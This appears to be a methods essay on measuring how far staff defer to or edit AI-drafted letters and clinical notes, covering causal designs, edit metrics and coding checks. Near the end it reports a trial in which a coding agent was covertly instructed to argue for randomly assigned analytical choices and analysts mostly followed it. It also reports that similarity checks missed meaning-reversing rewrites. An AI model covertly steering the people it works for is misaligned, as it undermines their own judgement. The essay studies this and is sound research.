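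Hospitals have a similar problem when they recalculate a patient's risk score throughout a stay and send an alert when it crosses a cutoff. Some evaluations compare patients by their highest score. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) shows that this can mislead because an early alert changes the patient's care, which changes later scores, even though the highest score correctly identifies who triggered an alert. In one constructed example, an alert that lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points appears to raise it by 1. Collecting more data or using a narrower range of scores around the cutoff doesn't remove the error. When drafts are regenerated, the final score also partly reflects how people responded to an earlier score.

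Researchers usually check for this kind of problem by looking for a pile-up of cases just above the cutoff. Regenerating a draft until it passes would tend to create one. Hait shows that in the hospital model, a smooth distribution of scores rules out bias only if alerts push later scores in one direction. If alerts raise some scores and lower others, the shifts can leave the number of cases near the cutoff unchanged and still distort the comparison.

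Hait's benchmark solution compares patients by their first score, which no alert has yet influenced, and then applies the fuzzy-threshold calculation. An office can compare cases by their first draft's score if it saves every draft, including the discarded ones. The fuzzy-threshold calculation is riskier with drafts. When a first draft fails, the recipient may get a different text as well as a review, so dividing the jump in outcomes by the change in the review rate would attribute the new text's effect to review. The undivided jump still measures the combined effect of failing the first check and everything staff then did about it.

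### Reviewers who edit more or less

A reviewer-assignment design can use a reviewer's tendency to edit, such as the share of drafts they change before sending, in place of a judge's override rate. The calculation is the same as for judges. If letters are randomly assigned to reviewers, the difference between two reviewers' complaint rates, divided by the difference between their edit rates, estimates the effect of an edit.

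When there are many reviewers, including the case under study in a reviewer's edit rate brings back some of the bias that the design should remove, because a difficult case that prompts an edit also makes the reviewer look like a heavier editor. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, recommend estimating each reviewer's tendency to edit from all the other cases and measuring it relative to colleagues who could have received the same case. Their example is US patent examiners, who work in specialist groups, so an examiner of software patents can be called lenient only by comparison with others in that group.

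It is harder to establish that reviewers differ only in how much they edit. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider the exclusion restriction reasonable for patent examiners unless they do something besides ruling on the patent, such as giving firms advice. Clinicians who review replies to patients give advice in nearly every message. Heavy editors may also be slower, warmer in tone or better at their jobs. According to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians who kept less than 10% of an AI draft spent a median of 100 seconds writing, compared with 74 seconds for those who kept more. Total response times were similar, so patients may not have noticed, but the gap shows that heavy editing can accompany other differences in how clinicians work.

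Monotonicity is also doubtful. It requires a heavy editor to change every draft a light editor would change. This would fail if one reviewer softened the tone of most letters but missed wrong payment amounts, while another corrected the amounts and changed little else. Chyn and colleagues describe a weaker condition, average monotonicity, which allows some exceptions while still giving the estimate a causal meaning. They warn, however, that the design generally fails when reviewers affect outcomes in several ways, unless strong conditions hold. Editing tone and editing substance are two such ways.

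Researchers can test some of this with saved drafts, which show whether each reviewer received drafts of similar quality before changing anything. They can also check whether heavy editors differ in speed, message length or experience. If two reviewers edit equally often but get different outcomes, something besides how often they edit matters, as it did for bail judges with similar release rates. Where the standard assumptions fail, *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) offers weaker ones that apply only when comparing the leniency of judges who share observable characteristics. For drafts, that might mean comparing reviewers with the same seniority and pace, though it wouldn't help with unrecorded differences.

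A simpler test compares outcomes across reviewers, without using edit rates. If the drafts are written first and then randomly assigned, all reviewers should have similar outcomes when none of them makes a difference. Differences too large to be due to chance show that at least some reviewers affect outcomes, whether through edits, delay or something else. Similar outcomes are only weak evidence that review has no effect, since equally good reviewers would produce them too.

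If one reviewer in an office changes almost nothing, that person's cases show roughly what happens to unreviewed drafts. The office can then estimate the effect of a colleague's review by comparing the outcomes of their cases. Angelova and colleagues had to extrapolate to an imaginary judge who released everyone, but a reviewer who approves nearly everything is probably easier to find. The comparison doesn't work if reviewers write their own prompts, because the drafts themselves then differ.

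### Staggered rollouts of a drafting tool

Rollouts need the least adaptation, since they don't depend on the form of the AI's output. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a large American business-software company. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and agents could send, edit or ignore them.

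Agents needed three hours of training before they got access, and only two people ran the sessions, so agents on the same team started at different times. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared changes in each agent's performance with changes among agents who didn't yet have the tool or never got it. Access raised problems resolved per hour by 0.30, or 15%, from a base of 1.97. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, with no significant change in the share of problems resolved or in customer satisfaction.

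Managers chose which agents got the tool first, which could have biased the result. Agents who eventually got it were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 among those who never did. Comparing changes removes any fixed gap between the groups, but not a difference in how fast they were improving. As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced each agent's own access date with the date the first person on their team got access. The estimated gain rose to 0.55, so there is no sign that the managers' choices had inflated it.

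The study also measured adherence, the share of the AI's suggestions that an agent adopted by copying the text or typing something very similar. Adherence averaged 38%, and the middle half of the monthly figures lay between 23% and 50%. Productivity rose by about 10% among the agents who followed suggestions least in their first month and by close to 25% among those who followed them most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that agents may follow suggestions more because they have more to gain from them. Adherence also measures agreement more than deference, because it counts agents who would have typed nearly the same reply anyway.

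The 15% gain does not measure the effect of review, because the comparison group worked without AI and no customer received the AI's suggestions without an agent in between. The result would look the same whether agents were improving poor suggestions or slowing down good ones. The system also normally made no suggestion in 30–40% of chats, so those chats had no draft to send.

A waiting-list trial has the same limitation even though it randomises the order of the rollout. For *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) recruited 52 volunteer physicians at UC San Diego Health in the summer of 2023 and randomly assigned 25 to get AI-drafted replies to patient messages immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later. Seventy physicians who hadn't volunteered served as an additional comparison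 group. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts was associated with 21.8% more time spent reading, 17.9% longer replies and no significant change in the time spent replying.

The finding on reply length is more convincing than the one on reading time. In the first three weeks, the median reply grew from 214 to 304 characters among physicians with the tool and shrank from 276 to 252 among those waiting for it. But median reading time rose almost as much in the waiting group (from 25 to 29 seconds) as in the group with the tool (from 26 to 31). The overall estimate for reading time therefore seems to depend heavily on the non-volunteers, who were not randomly assigned.

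Tai-Seale and colleagues also printed some drafts beside the replies physicians sent. One draft to a patient with elbow pain said that an x-ray or physiotherapy might be necessary. The physician kept the opening sentence about the patient's knee, said an x-ray was unlikely to show much, and asked for an examination first. In another case, the physician kept the good wishes for a holiday but questioned the dose of a drug that the draft offered to prescribe. These edits could matter a great deal to patients, but the trial measured time and length, and compared physicians who had drafts with physicians who didn't.

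To measure the effect of review as well, experts can grade the saved drafts alongside the replies staff sent. Alternatively, the organisation can drop review in some offices before others, instead of staggering the tool's rollout. This is reasonable only in offices where mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse.

### Wording that reaches the recipient

The most serious obstacle is measuring how a draft changed an outcome. A bail score generally affects the defendant only through the judge's decision. Narita and Yata write this form of the exclusion restriction as Y(d, 1) = Y(d, 0), meaning that once the decision d is fixed, the outcome is the same whatever the algorithm recommended. A drafted letter violates this restriction because the recipient reads its wording. Two people whose claims were refused may react differently if they receive different explanations.

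Suppose an office refuses 30% of claims without AI drafts and 35% with them. The drafted letters also explain the right to appeal more clearly, which raises the appeal rate among refused claimants from 10% to 20%. The share of all claimants who appeal then rises by 4 percentage points, from 3% to 7%. The 30% whom the office would have refused anyway account for 3 of those points and the additional refusals for 1, so 20% of the additional refusals led to an appeal. Dividing the 4-point rise in appeals by the 5-point rise in refusals would give 80%, four times the true figure, because it attributes the whole rise in appeals to the additional refusals.

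Something similar seems to have happened in a trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 new customer-service agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution in each chat. Customers rated agents with access more highly, but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant changed how agents communicated but not what company rules allowed them to offer. A researcher who used access to the assistant to estimate how agents' decisions affect ratings would credit the decisions with an improvement that probably came from speed and wording.

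The effect of using a draft is also hard to isolate in this trial. Access raised ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, but agents used a suggestion in only about 29% of their chats on an average day. Weaker agents used suggestions more (39% of chats in the lowest-rated fifth, 18% in the highest), so comparing users with non-users would mix the effect of use with differences in skill. Ni and colleagues instead estimated the effect of use by scaling up the effect of access, which gave 0.184 points. This assumes that access affects ratings only through the suggestions agents sent, edited or not. In support, they found no significant effects among the 17.9% of agents with access who never used a suggestion.

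That check misses the influence of suggestions that agents read but don't send. An agent who reads a suggestion and then types a reply from scratch counts as a non-user in that chat, even if the suggestion shaped the reply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents who had worked with their AI assistant for some months handled chats faster even when it was down, although those estimates are noisy. Access can evidently affect work even when agents send no suggestions. A single random switch also cannot separate the effect of sending suggestions unedited from the effect of sending them edited, because it changes both.

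A researcher can sometimes restore the exclusion restriction by recording the decision (grant or refuse, how much, by what date) and ignoring the prose. This works if the outcome can depend only on what the researcher recorded. For example, whether a refusal follows the benefit rules doesn't depend on how polite the letter is. It also works if the draft stays inside the office and the recipient gets a standard form letter, because the draft, like a bail score, can then affect the recipient only through the decision.

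Coding the decision separately from the wording doesn't help when the outcome is an appeal, a complaint or whether a patient follows advice, because wording can affect all of these. Sometimes the two are hard to separate. A coder could record that the physician replaced a possible x-ray with an examination, but whether the patient turns up may depend on how the physician explained it.

Researchers can still compare whole reviewed drafts with whole unreviewed ones. Changing the wording is part of what a reviewer does, so the consequences of those changes are part of the effect of review. Researchers need the exclusion restriction only when they attribute the effect to one channel, such as the decision, the number of edits or the use of a suggestion.

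| Design | What it estimates | Main requirements | Verdict for drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the score behind a recommendation | Deference to the recommendation | A single score and a fixed cutoff | Fails, because a draft has no such score |
| Threshold that decides which cases get a draft | Effect of assistance near the cutoff | A rule the researcher can rerun; nothing else changes at the cutoff | Works |
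| Threshold that decides which drafts get a reviewer | Effect of review near the cutoff | As above, plus first-draft scores if staff can regenerate | Works, and answers the question most directly |
| Reviewer assignment, using the tendency to edit | Effect of an edit | Random assignment, exclusion and monotonicity | Doubtful; more credible if the outcome depends only on a coded decision |
| Reviewer assignment, comparing outcomes directly | Whether it matters who reviews; effect of review if one reviewer changes almost nothing | Random assignment of drafts that already exist | Works |
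| Staggered rollout of the tool | Effect of assistance | Parallel trends and little anticipation | Works, but not for the effect of review |
| Staggered removal of review | Effect of review | Parallel trends; errors that are cheap to reverse | Works where an organisation can accept the risk |

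## Measuring how far reviewers depart from a draft

A reviewer can change one word of a draft letter, rewrite all of it or do anything in between, whereas a judge who receives a recommendation to release or detain someone can only follow or override it. Researchers who study drafts therefore have to decide what counts as a departure, and common measures can rank the same edits in opposite orders.

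### One letter, edited three ways

Suppose an AI system drafts this 20-word letter for a benefits office:

> We will stop your benefit in May because your savings are over the limit. You can appeal within 30 days.

Three reviewers each produce a different final version:

- **Correction:** the reviewer replaces "stop" with "reduce" and leaves the rest alone.
- **Reordering:** the reviewer moves the sentence about appeals to the beginning.
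- **Rewording:** the reviewer writes, "We will end your benefit in May since your savings exceed the limit. You have 30 days to appeal."

Only the correction changes what the claimant will live on.

| Measure | Correction | Reordering | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent unedited? | No | No | No |
| Edit distance, in words | 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Share of words retained | 95% | 40% | 53% |
| Cosine similarity of word counts | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
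| Decision changed? | Yes | No | No |
| Reasons or facts changed? | No | No | No |

Whether staff sent a draft unedited is the easiest measure to collect, but it treats a changed decision and a moved sentence alike. Where staff can discard a draft and start again, it also needs a third category for discarded drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians in three early deployments used between 12% and 20% of AI-drafted replies to patients. In one of the three, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Unless the software records which drafts staff discarded, a reply written from scratch looks like a very heavy edit.

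**Edit distance** usually means Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Researchers can count it in words or characters. The correction is one word edit, or six character edits. The reordering scores highest because moving a six-word sentence counts as six deletions and six insertions.

Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, propose a measure that handles moved text better. A compression algorithm splits a text into chunks, each the longest stretch that has already appeared. The distance is the number of extra chunks needed when the final version follows the draft:

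d(draft → final) = chunks(draft followed by final) − chunks(draft)

The reordered letter adds only a few chunks, because the algorithm can copy both sentences whole. Devatine and Abraham tested the measure on 800 edits that four accounting experts made to AI answers. Its correlation with editing time was 0.71, only slightly higher than the 0.68 for Levenshtein distance. When the starting text also included the reference material that the experts could paste from, the correlations were 0.81 for the measure and 0.59 for Levenshtein distance.

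These are good results for a measure of effort, but the effort an edit takes is a poor guide to its importance. *MindCopilot* (2026) points out that Levenshtein distance gives correcting a fact the same weight as a trivial change of characters, and proposes a distance that gives factual corrections more weight.

**The share of words retained** is often calculated as 1 − (word edits / words in the final version). This gives the reordered letter a score of 40%, although every word of the draft survives. It also exaggerates cuts. If a reviewer deletes half of a 20-word letter, there are 10 edits and 10 words left, so the score is zero.

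Another approach is to measure how much of the final text came from the AI. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) does this by matching sequences of words, and checks the results with a looser version that also catches paraphrases. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of student essays written with ChatGPT, includes the share of final words that the student wrote. It describes its measures as approximations of visible editing effort, not of how much thinking the student did.

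**Embedding similarity.** An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and software compares two texts by the angle between their vectors. The cosine of that angle is 1 when the vectors point the same way:

cosine = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The table uses a simpler vector, the count of each word, which readers can check by hand. The draft has 18 words that appear once and one ("your") that appears twice, so its vector's squared length is 18 + 2² = 22. The corrected letter's vector has the same length, and the letter differs from the draft in one word, which gives 21/22, or 0.95.

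Many embedding models respond mostly to wording, even though they use learned numbers instead of counts and so should score "stop" and "end" as similar. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a check that one AI system used to confirm that rewritten instructions still meant the same thing. The check flagged rewrites with similarity below 0.60, but it missed all 56 changes that broke the meaning because they scored above 0.83. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96.

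Frias also found that better models can partly distinguish reversals from paraphrases. When both shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest models gave the paraphrase the higher score in 79% to 90% of comparisons. But real reversals usually keep most of the original wording, unlike real paraphrases, so no single cutoff separated the two well. The test sets were small and had one annotator.

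**Coding** means that a person reads both versions and records whether the decision, the reasons or the facts changed. It is the only measure in the table that singles out the correction, but it is also the slowest.

### Weight of advice

All of these measures compare the final text with the draft. None shows how far the draft moved the reviewer, which is what deference means. Psychologists who study numerical advice have a measure for that, the weight of advice:

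weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a caseworker estimates that a claimant was overpaid by $400, sees an AI estimate of $600 and settles on $500. The weight of advice is the share of the gap between the two estimates that the caseworker moved, which here is 100/200, or 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser was described as low in quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the adviser was described as good.

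Even when decisions are numerical, an average can hide a mixture of strategies, a warning that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats from earlier research. A mean of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way to the advice, or from 30% of people adopting it fully while the rest ignore it. The ratio also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the initial estimate, because the denominator is then nearly zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting study, excluded such cases and cut off ratios outside the range 0 to 1. It put the weight on a human expert's advice at 0.44 by this method and 0.55 by a pooled regression.

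The bigger obstacle for drafts is that an office's log would hold the AI's $600 and the caseworker's final $500 but not the caseworker's initial estimate of $400. If the caseworker had already arrived at $500 before opening the draft, the log would look the same, but the weight would be 0 rather than 0.5. If the caseworker signs the $600 unchanged, the weight is undefined if their initial estimate was also $600 and 1 if it was anything else. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* raised this problem about people whose first answer matches the AI's.

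Changes to a letter are also harder to measure than changes to a number, because one letter can't be subtracted from another. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language-model output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which complicates older measures of reliance.

An office can avoid some of this by having the software ask reviewers, in a random sample of cases, for their intended decision, amount and main reason before it shows them the draft. The office can then calculate a weight of advice for the amount, and count how often reviewers who first disagreed with the draft's decision ended up adopting it. People may hold on to a view they have just written down, so deference in these cases could be lower than usual. Comparing final decisions in the sample with those in other cases would show whether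 asking first changed them.

Estimating the reviewer's contribution afterwards from the text is much less promising. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, tested a score based on how well a person's prompt helps a language model predict the final text. If the prompt cuts the text's surprise from 100 units to 40, the person's score is 60%. Amin and colleagues put eight random ID codes in the prompt and asked the model to copy them into a news article, which raised scores by 13 to 27 points. For one model, the same articles averaged 85% human when the evaluator had the full prompt and 15% when the codes were hidden from it. They conclude that such scores can't establish a person's contribution without evidence of how the text was produced, such as a record of what the person added.

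### What clinicians change

Many hospitals now use AI scribes, which draft a clinic note from a recording of the visit. Hospitals have the best field data because these scribes keep both the draft and the signed version. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with 31 volunteer physicians at UC Davis Health in July and August 2024. In the 960 notes with edit data, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, and averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of the notes unchanged.

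Heavy editing doesn't necessarily mean the drafts were bad. In the pilot, ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, about four times as much as family doctors, but gave full marks to all 26 drafts whose quality they rated. Only three of these specialists took part, so the heavy editing may reflect personal style.

Light editing isn't a reliable sign of good drafts either. Across all specialties, physicians found an error that could have caused serious harm in 19 of the 356 drafts they rated. These included a wrong dose and a false statement that the patient had diabetes, either of which a physician could fix by changing a few words. The published figures don't link these ratings to the edits, so we can't tell whether the unedited notes were accurate or whether physicians hadn't read them.

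Editing habits differ widely at other hospitals too. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, grouped 207 clinicians at UC Irvine by how much they changed the medical and everyday terms in AI-drafted notes. They classed 175 as moderate editors and 28 as heavy ones. The other four changed essentially nothing, so their cases might stand in for unreviewed drafts. Specialty did not clearly explain the groups. Both kinds of term became nearly 30% less frequent between draft and final note, which suggests that much of the editing was cutting. The retained-words formula exaggerates this kind of edit.

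In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) coded 713 edits from 200 notes to find out what the edits were about. Software marked every changed word, and coders then read the surrounding sentences and gave each edit as many of 11 codes as fitted.

| Subject of the edit | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and lab orders | 40.0% |
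| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Swaps between everyday and medical terms | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Empathy and politeness | 3.1% |

Most edits therefore changed clinical content, not style. That is encouraging, but Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. A changed dose could mean the clinician caught an error, introduced one, or added a detail that never came up in the recorded conversation.

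Reviewers rarely change how certain a draft sounds, but changing a single word can alter its meaning. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, searched 62,811 note sections for words that strengthen or weaken a claim. Clinicians' replacements made the text less certain in 5.48% of sections and more certain in 4.01%. The most frequent swap was "likely" for "possibly", which could affect whether the next doctor orders a test. The percentages are rough because the word list also counted "or" and "if" as hedges.

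### Small changes inside large ones

A one-word change is easy to spot on its own but may be harder to notice when the surrounding text has changed too. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested this in a November 2026 audit of 80 short passages, each with one planted change to how strong, frequent or precise a claim was, such as "roughly" to "exactly". In one condition, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In the other, a language model reworded everything except the altered sentence. Reviewers then judged whether each version kept the meaning of the original.

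Rewording the text around a planted change raised the rate of false approval by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points, depending on the reviewer. In a passage about how people often mistake familiarity for understanding, the planted change replaced "often" with "always". One reviewer rejected that change on its own but approved it inside a reworded passage, calling the shift "minor". Giving reviewers a short checklist of features to look at, such as frequency, certainty and scope, cut false approvals of the reworded passages by 24.0 to 76.0 points.

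All four reviewers were language models, so the audit doesn't show how often people make this mistake. Kaliutau also reports that 20 of 24 reworded passages checked by hand may have changed meaning in some other way. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole rewrite, including any new errors, and not just distraction. The audit is most relevant to offices that use a language model to code their reviewers' edits, because the model could miss a changed commitment in the letters that reviewers reworded most.

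### Why edit size is not a dose

Comparing outcomes between lightly and heavily edited drafts can give a misleading picture of whether editing helps, because reviewers may edit hard drafts more. Suppose an office reviews 1,000 drafts. Of these, 900 are easy, and 2% of them are wrong after light editing. The other 100 are hard, and heavy editing reduces the share that are wrong from 40% to 20%. The heavily edited drafts are then wrong ten times as often as the lightly edited ones, even though the editing helped.

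Anyone comparing final versions would find errors in 20% of heavily edited letters and 2% of lightly edited ones. This makes heavy editing look harmful, although it halved the errors in the drafts that received it, because reviewers edited bad drafts more heavily. Adjusting for the difficulty of each case would help if the office had recorded it, but reviewers often respond to details in the file that are not in the database.

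The remedy is to grade the saved drafts as well as the final letters. If 3% of the easy drafts were wrong before editing, light editing removed 9 errors from 900 letters and heavy editing removed 20 from 100. In that case, review cut the overall error rate from 6.7% to 3.8%. This still doesn't show what heavy editing would do to an easy draft, which has few errors to fix and many correct parts that edits could make wrong. Randomly assigning drafts to reviewers who edit more or less would even out the difficulty, though these reviewers may also differ in other ways.

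The bias can also go in the opposite direction. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), 297 people with a computer-science background each edited three abstracts of published papers. The study randomized whether the abstracts were the human originals or versions by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and whether the editors knew which they had. Other researchers then voted on whether each edited abstract did justice to the original.

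Editors who didn't know the source changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones. When editors knew the source, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. Most of the variation in how much people edited came from differences between editors, and almost none came from differences between abstracts. Editors with doctorates changed the AI-written abstracts more than the human-written ones.

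Hazra and colleagues found that abstracts with more edits were more likely to be accepted, the opposite of the benefits example. This is no better evidence of a dose effect, because conscientious editors may make both more changes and better ones. Acceptance rates in the four randomised groups ranged from 71% to 77%, with no significant differences. Editors who knew they had AI text made slightly fewer changes than those who didn't, and their abstracts did slightly better. Both differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that more editing gets an abstract accepted.

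### What to record, and how to check it

An office that wants to know what its reviewers do to drafts should keep five things:

1. The first draft, any regenerated drafts and the final version, with a label for unedited, edited or discarded.
2. The number of word edits, with moved passages counted separately. This is useful for tracking workload and for noticing when a reviewer's habits suddenly change.
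3. Codes for whether the decision, reasons, facts, degree of certainty or instructions to the recipient changed.
4. For a sample of cases, a grade for whether the draft and the final version were each correct. This separates errors that reviewers fixed from errors they introduced.
5. For a random subset, the reviewer's opinion before seeing the draft.

The measurement depends mostly on the codes, so they need checking. Two coders should independently read each sampled pair of texts side by side, in random order and labelled only A and B. They should not know which version is the draft, who reviewed it or what happened afterwards. Otherwise a coder who expects people to improve on AI text may see improvements that aren't there. The sample should include plenty of letters with only one or two changed words, because a random sample may contain few of the small edits that reverse a decision.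 The office then has to weight the results to match the actual mix of letters.

Raw agreement between coders is misleading when important changes are rare. If each coder marks 10% of letters as having a changed decision, they would agree on 82% of letters by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If coders would agree on 82% of letters by chance, actual agreement on 90% gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Guo and colleagues' eight coders reached 0.568 after training and settled their remaining disagreements by discussion. Codes for a benefits letter should be easier to apply than codes for notes from 33 medical specialties. An office should still report kappa for each code separately, since coders may agree about decisions but not about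 reasons.

An office with many thousands of letters will probably want software to do most of the coding. The office can test the software against the blind human codes, measuring what share of the changed decisions it finds and how many harmless edits it flags. The test should include planted one-word changes surrounded by rewording, as in Kaliutau's audit, and paraphrases that keep the meaning. It should also use letters from a team whose letters were not used to tune the software. Frias set up a rule that combined embedding similarity with word overlap, then tried it on two other collections of texts. Its average accuracy across faithful and unfaithful rewrites was 75% on one collection but only 53% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

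## Varying what the draft says

Researchers can vary what the drafts propose when every reviewer works from an AI draft and there are no unaided decisions for comparison. Suppose a benefits office is recovering overpayments, and its rules let a claimant repay over either 6 or 12 months. Before the AI writes each draft, software picks one of the two periods at random, with equal odds, for the draft to propose. The pick is unrelated to the claimant, so reviewers who decide for themselves should choose 12 months equally often under either proposal. If they choose 12 months in 70% of cases when the draft proposes it, and in 40% when the draft proposes 6, then proposing 12 months instead of 6 has raised the share of 12-month decisions by 30 percentage points.

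An AI system's lean is the option that its operators have set it to favour on a question with more than one defensible answer. With two options, A and B:

effect of the lean = P(result is A | lean A) − P(result is A | lean B)

This measures deference without anyone having to work unaided or write down an opinion first. However, it compares two drafts with each other, so it can't show how either one changed what reviewers would have decided without a draft. If reviewers working alone would have chosen 12 months in 65% of cases, drafts proposing 12 months raised that share by only 5 points, while drafts proposing 6 months lowered it by 25. Assigning drafts by coin flip measures the 30-point total but not how much of it came from each draft.

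### The randomised-lean trial

*Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 50 analysts experienced in causal inference. Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, which also employs or funds the three researchers. A Chinese press report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), describes the set-up. A fictional farming cooperative had offered its members an advisory service, and about 40% had joined. The board wanted to know whether to roll the service out or discontinue it, and would keep it only if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, but had not defined productivity.

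The analysts therefore had to make four choices, each with two defensible options, before they could estimate the gain. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists them. Any one choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which way the agent leaned. The agent had hidden instructions to treat the lean as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that choice, and make the strongest case the data allowed. It was told not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. The analysts did not know about the lean.

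Across the four choices, analysts went with the lean 86% of the time.

| Choice | Options | Followed the lean | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% | 80 points |
| Comparison method | Difference-in-differences, or adjusted levels | 82% | 64 points |
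| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% | 62 points |

### From agreement to effect

An agreement rate of 86% sounds like an effect of 86 points, or perhaps of 36, since 50% would agree by chance. The effect is actually 72 points. When the agent leaned towards option A, 86% of analysts chose A. When it leaned towards B, 86% chose B, so 14% chose A. Switching the lean therefore moved the share choosing A from 14% to 86%. The two agreement rates need not be equal for this to work:

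effect = agreement under lean A − (1 − agreement under lean B) = 2 × average agreement − 1

If a coin flip decides which method the agent recommends, analysts who ignore the recommendation will still agree with it 50% of the time on average, even if one method is much more popular. Suppose 80% of analysts would choose difference-in-differences whatever the agent recommended. They would agree with the agent 80% of the time when it recommended that method and 20% of the time when it recommended the other. The average is 50%, which implies no effect. Unlike a coin flip, the recommendation in the Dane County bail trial depended on the same facts the judges considered, and deference accounted for only 5.6 points of their agreement with it.

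The shortcut requires both leans to count equally. If two-thirds of drafts leaned towards an option that 80% of reviewers preferred anyway, agreement would be 60% even if the drafts had no influence, and the formula would give a 20-point effect. Researchers should therefore calculate agreement separately for each lean and then average the two.

With more than two options, reviewers match the draft by chance less often. If the draft's option is drawn at random from k equally likely options, and reviewers either adopt it or ignore it, the share who adopt it is (agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where agreement is the share of decisions that match the draft. With three repayment plans and 60% agreement, 40% of reviewers adopt the draft's option.

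The 72 points are a net figure, like the 5.6 in Dane County. If the lean never pushed anyone the other way, it determined 72% of the choices. The other 28% would have gone the same way regardless, and half of those matched the lean by chance, which accounts for the rest of the 86%. If some analysts did react against the agent, the lean caused more than 72% to follow it, but at most 86%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 60 to 83 points, and even the low end is very large for people who make these choices professionally.

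### The recommendation and the steps before it

The agent also had a random lean on the final recommendation, but it mattered much less there. The estimated effect was 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), just short of conventional statistical significance. In the raw figures, 54% of analysts recommended a rollout when the agent favoured one, compared with 36% when it opposed one. Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the lean led analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, and found an effect of 23 points (p = 0.110). Each analyst made four analytical choices but only one recommendation, so the trial had much less data for detecting an effect on recommendations.

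The effect may have been smaller for the recommendation because analysts already had an estimate by then and the board had a threshold, which left less room for judgement. But the agent had already influenced how they arrived at that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the leans on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. Four randomly assigned two-way leans have 16 possible combinations, which is a lot for so few analysts, so the 82% needs checking on new participants. Still, it suggests that a test of only the final decision can miss most of an agent's influence. An office that randomised only "grant" or "refuse" in its drafts could miss it in the same way if the draft also settled which income to count and which months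 to include.

### Analysts who had already taken a side

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that on 77% of the choices, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet. Teammates ordinarily accept reasonable suggestions when they have no view of their own, and this would produce a high agreement rate.

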